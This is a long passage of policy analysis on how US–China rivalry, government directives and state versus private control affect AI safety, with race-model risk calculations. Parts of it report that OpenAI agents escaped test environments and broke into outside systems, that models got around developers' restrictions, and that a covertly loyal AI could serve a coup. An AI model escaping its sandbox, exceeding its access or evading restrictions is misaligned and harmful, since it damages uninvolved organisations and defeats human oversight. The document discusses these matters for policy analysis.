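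If Kane and Chaudhry are right, safety measures do not always slow a government down in the way that Armstrong and colleagues assume. A government that only wanted to beat its rival would then do some testing. The Army is trying to reduce the time that testing takes. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a new system for approving software faster, in which the most advanced AI models will soon help with security tests. This could speed up deployment without lowering standards, as long as the AI models find the flaws that human testers would have found.

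### A more careful memorandum in June

President Trump signed two further directives in June 2026. The first, on 2 June, told the National Security Agency to decide which AI models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily submit these models for government review before release.

The second, on 5 June, was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump also uses rivalry to justify haste, complaining that previous administrations slowed adoption while competitors deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight. But he requires testing, and he defines two terms close in meaning to "alignment", which Hegseth left undefined. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward given objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.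 The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

Commentators disagree about whether this made policy safer. Klare reads both directives as a turn toward caution. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language about human accountability but drops the earlier layers of review before deployment.

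Kane and Chaudhry complain that the June memorandum names no office to make sure AI is safe and provides no money for the work. They are right about the money, but Trump assigns the testing methods to the secretary of war, acting through the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. They also attribute a one-month deadline for deploying new models to this memorandum, but that 30-day target comes from Hegseth. The published memorandum sets no such deadline, though it says the best models should be available "without delay".

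The administration still aimed for speed but had become more specific about control than it was in January. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their developers' restrictions. Klare also cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that criminals or foreign states could use it to break into important computer systems. According to Klare, AI experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or were about to.

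Fear of a rival therefore seems to have contributed to a precaution. Competition gives a state good reason to protect its computers and keep its weapons under control, because failures there help the enemy. It gives a state less reason to hold back a system that works well for its owner but adds a small risk of disaster for everyone. Much of what the June directives require is about protecting computers and controlling weapons.

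### Looser rules for the sake of competitiveness

Governments also cite economic rivalry when they relax rules for civilian AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified it by saying that the United States was racing adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies could win only if they were free from cumbersome regulation.

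Trump's order had another justification that did not depend on China. A company that sells the same product in 50 states would rather follow one set of rules than 50, and Trump also asked his advisers to draft a uniform federal policy. But a uniform policy could be strict, and the reason he gave for a light one was the race with China. An administration that already disliked regulation would have found that reason convenient, so we can't tell from the order alone how much China mattered.

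The European Union compares itself with the United States as well as China. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind both countries in advanced technology and listed regulation among the causes. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would start by December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by August 2028 instead of August 2027.

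The Commission presented the proposal as part of a drive to make European business more competitive. It also had a practical reason for a delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. That could have justified one even without foreign competition in AI, but competitiveness better explains why the Commission combined the delay with other cuts to companies' paperwork.

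The proposal did not postpone the AI Act duties that matter most for preventing a catastrophe, which began in August 2025. These require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include loss of human control. However, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability law because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. European governments thus gave up one way of making firms pay for the harm they cause, in a year when officials were under pressure to help the same firms compete.

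The EU's AI Act has never applied to military AI, because it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. EU governments insist on controlling national security themselves, so the exemption can't be attributed to a sudden fear of losing an AI race. But it means that Europe's strictest AI law doesn't cover the uses of AI most affected by rivalry between states.

The European case also shows that competition between friendly countries can loosen rules. Few Europeans would regard American success in AI as a disaster, so enmity as the models define it is low. As in the earlier example of two allied countries, the fear of losing business is enough to loosen rules. That fear should have more effect on rules that fall mainly on European developers, or on European companies that want to use AI, than on rules for products sold in Europe, which American and Chinese companies also have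 to follow.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

American officials often justify developing AI quickly by saying that China is racing too. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Such a programme would be a response to Chinese competition if China is already trying to build AGI first, but it could prompt China to start if it is not.

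China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 its central government set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as industry, science, health care and public administration. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He called for self-reliance in technology and an emphasis on applications, and warned of unprecedented risks.

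China's spending fits this reading. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. In February, Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. By comparison, Hegseth counts on hundreds of billions of dollars in private American investment in his memorandum. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably try to close that gap, at least for one or two leading laboratories.

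The case that China is racing rests partly on other official texts. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Chinese companies have been clearer about their goals. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was working toward superintelligence.

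The Chinese government's largest investments may support both wider use of AI and progress toward AGI. In 2024 it created a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the domestic chip industry. Better chips would help China spread AI through its economy, protect itself from American export controls and train more advanced models. Building many applications also gives companies revenue and experience they can use for frontier research. China could therefore get close to AGI without adopting it as a national goal.

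The evidence that China is pursuing a broad programme of AI applications is stronger than the evidence that its government is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose search for such a race is described earlier, came to the same conclusion in 2025. A secret project remains possible, but China is short of advanced chips, so how it allocates them could reveal one. A government racing to AGI would direct its scarce chips to a few laboratories for training larger models, while one that mainly wanted applications would let many companies use them to serve customers. Another sign of a secret project would be Chinese companies suddenly ceasing to publish their best models.

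China's military is a partial exception, since its leaders have said for years that they expect future wars to depend on AI. The American and Chinese armed forces may well be racing to adopt the technology, as Hegseth describes. That race has no fixed end point, so a lead this year would not necessarily decide the outcome. Officials who treat evidence of this military competition as evidence of a race to AGI would have reason to take much larger risks than the competition requires.

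Despite international competition, China is evidently willing to slow its AI companies down to address a risk that its leaders care about. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. The assessment focuses mainly on political content. The rules would do little to stop an accident inside a laboratory, because they exempt systems that companies develop without offering them to the public.

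### What the talks commit anyone to

The same governments have begun to discuss limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

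US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

A third development involved many more countries. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement,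 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

| Step | What governments have agreed to | What they remain free to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | To talk about AI | Develop and deploy any system |
| Incident channel | To have a way of contacting each other | Decide not to use it |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing specific | Disagree about what the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A principle, by Bessent's spoken account | Decide what counts as involvement |
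| Geneva decision | To work on a text for two years | Build autonomous weapons and reject the text |

None of these steps requires a government to delay a system or let inspectors examine one. The incident channel doesn't make accidents less likely, but it may still be useful because it makes them less likely to cause a war. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid by mistake, Chinese leaders might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them.

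The promise to keep people involved in military decisions has a narrower precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by doing so, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision. They would have to give up more to extend the principle to all military decisions, because a drone that has lost radio contact can continue its mission only if it can act by itself. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same drone could wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that an inspector might never see.

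The United States and Russia may be sincere in citing verification as a reason for their reluctance in Geneva, but both also want the weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. DefenseScoop (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. That is about a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish.

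The effect of such weak commitments depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise changes nothing, but in a coordination game, a believable statement of intent can persuade both sides to hold back. The dialogue could help if American and Chinese leaders already fear a disaster more than they want to win, but they have little reason to believe each other when laboratories are secret and promises are unwritten.

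### Rivalry as a cause and as an excuse

Officials who would have cut a safeguard anyway have a reason to mention China, because it makes the cut sound necessary. Rivalry caused the cut only if they would have kept the safeguard without a rival. No one can test this directly by removing the rival, but some comparisons approximate that test.

One comparison is between the Biden and Trump administrations, which both faced China as a rival. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security, which Trump's June memorandum replaced. Biden also wanted faster adoption and warned of losing ground to competitors, but he required reviews before deployment, which Trump later dropped. The difference seems to come more from the two presidents' views of regulation than from China. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, which may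 have made the Trump administration more anxious.

The Trump administration paid more attention to testing and control in June 2026 than it had in January, although China had become no less of a rival. Competition alone doesn't explain this change, because a stronger rival should have made the administration less careful. Evidence of what the new models could do apparently outweighed the pressure to compete.

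A government competing with a rival may still slow down for other goals. Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days, but he also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" and new contract terms that would allow the military any lawful use of a model. His department then cut off a leading American supplier, Anthropic, in a dispute over limits on use. He accepted the extra work and risk of delay for political reasons and to keep control of the technology, much as China's leaders accept delays to control what chatbots say. A government that makes such exceptions can't plausibly claim that its rival leaves no time for safety.

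The comparisons suggest that rivalry mattered more to some decisions than to others. The 30-day target and the order to weigh risks as if at war are hard to imagine without a foreign rival, because a military with no capable enemy would have little use for getting the newest model a few months sooner. The objectivity benchmarks and the vacancies in the oversight office would probably have existed anyway. The challenge to state AI laws and Europe's postponement fall in between, since each had a domestic reason that rivalry made easier to defend.

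Rivalry that officials cite only as an excuse can become a real cause of their decisions, because talk of a race can start one. If Hegseth's memorandum made Chinese officials hurry, American officials could point to that haste the next time they wanted to waive a test.

An offer of mutual restraint would show more clearly than any of these comparisons whether officials cut safeguards because of a rival or for other reasons. Officials who cut them only because of a rival should welcome a limit that binds both sides and that each can verify, since it would remove their reason for taking the risk. Those who refused such a limit would have to explain what else they wanted from moving fast. The United States and China have not yet proposed one, so neither government has had to respond to such an offer.

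## What changes when a government takes AI development over from firms

A government that took over AI development from competing firms would end the race between them, but it would then have to race foreign governments itself. Whether the danger rose or fell would depend on how many competitors were left, how hostile they were, how much harm they took into account, who could check on them, and how other countries responded.

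### Fewer competitors with more to fear from each other

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues described earlier, the risk of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability is

*1 − μ/(en)*

where *n* is the number of competitors, *e* their enmity and *μ* the importance of capability. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose *μ* is 1 and six firms, some American and some Chinese, compete with an enmity of 0.3. The risk is 44%. Now the two governments take over, so *n* falls to 2. If each government thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the risk rises to 50%. If enmity is 0.6, it falls to 17%.

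The transfer lowers the risk only if enmity between the governments is below 0.9, which is three times the enmity between the firms, because there are now a third as many competitors. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the firms' risk is 56%, and the transfer lowers it only if enmity between the governments is below 0.75.

| Competitors | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows all |
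|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms | 0.3 | 44% | 56% |
| Two governments | 0.6 | 17% | 48% |
| Two governments | 0.9 | 44% | 63% |
| Two governments | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| One government and two foreign firms | 0.6 | 44% | 59% |

In the last row, only one side centralises. The US government merges the four American firms, while the two Chinese firms stay independent. Three competitors remain, so when none of them knows any competitor's capability, including its own, the merger reduces the risk only if enmity is below 0.6.

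The formula gives every pair of competitors the same enmity, but the effect of a transfer depends on how hostile American and Chinese firms already are to each other. If they already fear each other's victory almost as much as their governments do, a transfer adds little hostility to offset the benefit of having fewer competitors. If they think of each other mainly as business competitors, the transfer could make the race much more bitter. The formula also leaves out regulators, secrecy, agreements between competitors and the extra computing power of a merged project.

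### How much each competitor has to lose

An enmity of 0.3 may be too low for firms. Suppose the shareholders of a company worth $1.75 trillion would double their money if it won the race, keep what they had if a rival won, and lose everything in a disaster. A rival's victory is then half as bad for them as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5, and six such firms produce a risk of 67%. If losing the race would bankrupt the company, limited liability leaves its shareholders with nothing more to lose in a disaster, so enmity is 1 and the risk with six firms is 83%.

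Two governments can't produce a risk above 50% in this version of the model, so transferring development to them would lower the risk whenever enmity between the firms was above one third, however high the enmity between the governments. The people who run AI companies presumably care about their own survival as well as shareholder returns, which should make them more careful than this calculation implies.

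Governments have more to lose than firms do. In the earlier example of a disaster that kills 10% of people everywhere, enmity was only 0.5 even when a Chinese victory would harm the United States as much as an American victory would benefit it. At that level of enmity, the formula gives zero risk for two governments.

This is the best argument for government control, but it holds only if officials believe AI could cause a disaster, and their low spending on safety gives some reason to doubt that they do. An official who thinks AI can't cause a disaster won't take into account the deaths one would cause, and may consider losing to China the worst possible outcome.

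### How China might respond

The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) examines what would happen to both races if the United States and its allies merged their projects. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

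Merging Western developers into one government project would probably reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives along with the pressure to hurry.

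The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power could speed up its research and lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead can afford to slow down later. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why this might not happen:

- China might centralise its own development in response, and might be faster and more efficient at it.
- A single Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies.
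- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from.
- Chinese spies would find one well-guarded project harder to rob than several companies, but they would also try harder.

Political pressure could also cancel out the benefit of a longer lead. If a government created the project to beat China, its leaders would struggle to justify pausing while China continued, so they might refuse to pause at the critical moment even if they had more time than separate companies would have had. A project justified by safety would have less of this problem, though its leaders might need to talk about China to get funding.

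Hadshar and Davidson stress that they are very uncertain, but their best guess is that racing between the United States and China would intensify and that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project close to the president would have no Western competitor, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody secretly trained its AI to be loyal to a small group, which could then use it to seize power.

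They would also change their minds if China had too little computing power to respond, because the Western lead would then grow and the race would become calmer. The same is true if regulating separate companies proved impossible, or if the danger of AI escaping control were large enough to outweigh the danger of a coup. They put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could accept their account of the effects and still prefer a single project if it made AI safer.

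### Whether a government project would lengthen the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. He thought AI laboratories and cloud companies could work under government direction, much as weapons suppliers work with the Pentagon, without outright nationalisation.

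Aschenbrenner thought a government-run project would make AI safer because it would protect the American lead. He argued that a country one or two years ahead could stop to solve an unexpected safety problem, which a lead of only one or two months would not allow. With a secure lead, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

This reasoning agrees with the race models in which a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. It is less convincing if the country behind responds by taking bigger risks or attacking data centres, and an openly military project gives that country more reason to do either. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. The United States did not slow its nuclear weapons programme when it learned that Germany had no bomb.

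The United States may not need to merge its companies' AI projects to gain time, because duplicated research would waste relatively little of its computing advantage over China. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Suppose China has 1 unit and uses half of it for research. If a single American project matched that research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, against China's 0.5, or 17 times as many. If four American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as many.

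Research speed increases less than proportionally with computing power. Parrack thinks that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could then slow down considerably and still match its rival's pace, provided that nobody stole its results. Better security is therefore important whether the government or a company runs the laboratory, and the government could provide it to private companies without taking them over.

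The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column for The Free Press, that nationalisation would shorten a country's technological lead. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argued that private companies built the strongest models, governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software, and a state takeover would hand the lead to competitors.

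Cowen and Aschenbrenner both want the United States to stay ahead but disagree about which kind of organisation can do it. There is little direct evidence, since no government has built a frontier model. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can move very fast with the help of private contractors, but it had a fairly clear technical goal, whereas AI companies have to keep changing their methods. A project that kept the companies' staff and let them run the research might avoid much of the inefficiency Cowen fears, but it would also leave a good deal of control with the companies.

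He also worries about what a government would do after winning. In the closing passage he quotes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that "the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes the bad guy itself". He cites the Vietnam War as a case where America was not a force for good, and he thinks the country might behave worse if nothing constrained it.

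If other governments expect an unconstrained United States to mistreat them, an American victory in the AI race looks worse to them and enmity increases. A company that won the race might also abuse its power, but unlike a government, it wouldn't already have an army.

### Losing the people who can say no

A government can fine a private developer, inspect it or order it to stop. If the government becomes the developer, one part of the state has to regulate another, which may be more powerful. In the American nuclear programme, civilian power stations needed a licence but the government's own plutonium plants didn't, which suggests that a government might exempt its own AI project from rules it applies to firms. It could give a separate agency real power over the project, but it would have to keep following that agency's decisions even when a rival seemed close.

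Victims would also lose some of their right to sue. People can sue the US federal government only where it has agreed to let them, and the law that generally allows such suits excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1987 a federal appeals court applied this exclusion to reject claims from people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. A court could treat the decision to deploy a risky AI system the same way.

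Liability works better for accidents that a company could afford to pay for, and firms have already caused some. According to Parrack, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. None of them had agreed to take part in the company's experiments, so these incidents are a clear example of an externality under private control.

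According to Parrack, OpenAI's mistakes have also delayed it by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Similar accidents in a secret government project might have caused less delay, because the public would not have known about them and foreign victims might never have learned who had broken into their systems.

Private companies aren't open either. The journalist Sam Biddle needed a lawsuit to get the military contracts concerning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that he described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). But a company can choose to let outsiders examine its work. Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*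 (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A military project would be unlikely to let a nonprofit publish a finding like that.

Secrecy protects a lead from spies, but it also hides a slowdown from rivals who might have slowed down too if they had known about it. If a government project stopped releasing its best models, Chinese officials could no longer test them and might assume that development was moving faster than it was.

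### The dispute over Claude

The US government and Anthropic have already disagreed about how to use a frontier AI system. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted contracts to permit any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

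Both sides cited safety concerns. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. President Trump and Hegseth also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

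The courts have also disagreed. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

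Anthropic then asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, warning that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the full court will probably rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

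The dispute was about how to use a model, so it doesn't show which side would take more care to prevent a catastrophe during development. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was right. Many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic's own terms allowed a great deal of military work.

Because Anthropic is a private company, it could refuse the department, explain its refusal in public and take the government to court. If the department had owned Claude, the people who thought it too unreliable for autonomous weapons would have been government employees, who could object internally or resign. Anthropic estimates the cost of its refusal at billions of dollars in lost business. The refusal also had a limited effect, because the department had several other firms to choose from and brought other companies onto its most classified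 networks in May.

### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, would start in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

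Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so it can use the six weeks to find better methods for the postponed run.

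Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waiting periods to matter more, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. His estimates assume that developers apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
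|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic bore the commercial cost of its delay, though most of the benefit would go to other people. This is some evidence that firms sometimes take precautions without being forced to. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, although other news may have moved the price. But the effect was tiny compared with what many people think is necessary. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

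The Pentagon's January strategy set a 30-day target for deploying new models, which makes the government look more impatient than Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because deploying a finished model is different from training a new one. Anthropic is also only one firm, and OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's computers in the same year. Private control seems to have produced both the most visible act of caution and the most visible accidents, but the government has not had to make the same decisions.

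A government, unlike Anthropic, could make every developer in the country wait at the same time, so that no company would lose ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. Amodei says that some agreements he wants between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government can solve this problem by passing a law, without owning the companies.

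### Private firms in a race between states

Competition between countries also affects AI development when private companies lead it. Amodei refuses to support a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as ABC News quotes him. A government would give the same reason, but unlike a government, a company has no power to negotiate with those states.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and every country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, which implies that they don't expect their employers to solve the problem by themselves.

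States also influence private developers directly. The dispute over Claude shows a government using its power as a customer to make a firm drop its limits. Governments also pay for chips and research, and companies encourage this spending. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the biggest companies ask for ambitious and unconditional public support so that they can reach AGI before China.

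A private firm does not account for most of the harm it could do to others, and the government that should correct this may hold back for fear of helping a foreign rival. The case for a government takeover is therefore stronger than it would be if private firms faced no foreign competition, and the case for regulation is weaker.

### Arrangements between private and state control

Most serious proposals fall between leaving companies alone and taking them over. Amodei's November essay proposed a law based on five principles, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it. Lifland argues that the government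 should have this power, despite many problems, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

Because of his company's experience, Amodei wants a well-defined procedure that prevents officials from blocking models arbitrarily or in secret. A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it against a company it dislikes. Anxiety about China can also lead a government to approve a model it should stop.

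Regulators may also fail for a technical reason. In one common proposal, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before it can continue. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could do the same dangerous things with official approval. Lifland and his colleagues prefer a limit on the computing power a company may use for AI research, which would depend less on judgement.

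*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that stricter US regulation could come before an international agreement, partly because it would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American models.

Another approach is to regulate AI companies like railways or electricity suppliers. *The national security case for public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms. Other businesses would then lose less by coming second, because they could still buy access to the best systems. This requirement would not reassure a foreign government unless it also applied to foreign customers.

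A government might instead buy part of a company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) discusses the Trump administration's interest in owning stakes in AI firms, including an offer involving 5% of OpenAI. A small stake gives a government little control, but also a financial reason to want the company to succeed.

Suppose the United States owned 5% of a company worth $1.75 trillion, and a new safety rule would lower the company's value by 10%. The government would lose $8.75 billion. Using the earlier figure of $480 trillion for American losses in a disaster, the rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that disaster by one in 55,000. The stake should therefore hardly affect a government that believes the danger is real, though it could matter more to officials who see the share price every day and have never experienced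 an AI catastrophe.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what a central project may do. It could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models close to the state of the art with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need permission from a central body to train a much more capable system. Either design would let a government control the most dangerous step while leaving outsiders with enough knowledge to notice abuse. They warn that a project with enormous power might ignore its limits, and they have not seen a plan they consider robust enough to prevent this.

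They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either system matters more than whether there is one project or several. This seems right for domestic dangers such as a coup. A foreign rival might react less to the details, because it would struggle to tell a carefully limited project from one that only claimed to be limited.

### Treaties and joint projects

Only governments can sign treaties, which gives them a way out of the race that firms lack. But a government doesn't have to own an industry to make a treaty about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, allows international inspectors to visit private chemical plants. A government needs enough legal authority over its companies to make them comply and admit inspectors. Direct control might make compliance quicker, but it might also make the government less willing to sign, since it would be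 limiting its own programme and showing foreigners its secrets.

Lifland proposes that the United States first pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to keep its lead. The government would need the power to stop several companies and restart them later, which strong regulation could provide.

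A joint international project would go further and put the most advanced development under an organisation that the rival states ran together. In the formula from the start of this section, one project with no competitor gives a risk of zero. A single project would have no rival to hurry it, but it could still make mistakes, so the formula overstates the benefit. A joint project would also concentrate more power than any national project, with no equally capable outsider to expose abuse.

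In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear development. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and wanted the American weapons destroyed first. It also objected to inspections and to losing its veto over punishments, and the negotiations failed.

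AI presents a similar problem of timing. The leading country has to share its advantage before it can be sure that the others will keep their promises, and a country that is behind has to stop competing before it receives anything. The country hosting a joint project's data centres could also seize them. Splitting the computing power between the United States and China would make a seizure less useful, but either could leave the project with half the equipment and everything its scientists had learned.

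The two governments could start with joint safety research or shared inspections of large data centres, and neither would require them to take AI development away from private companies.
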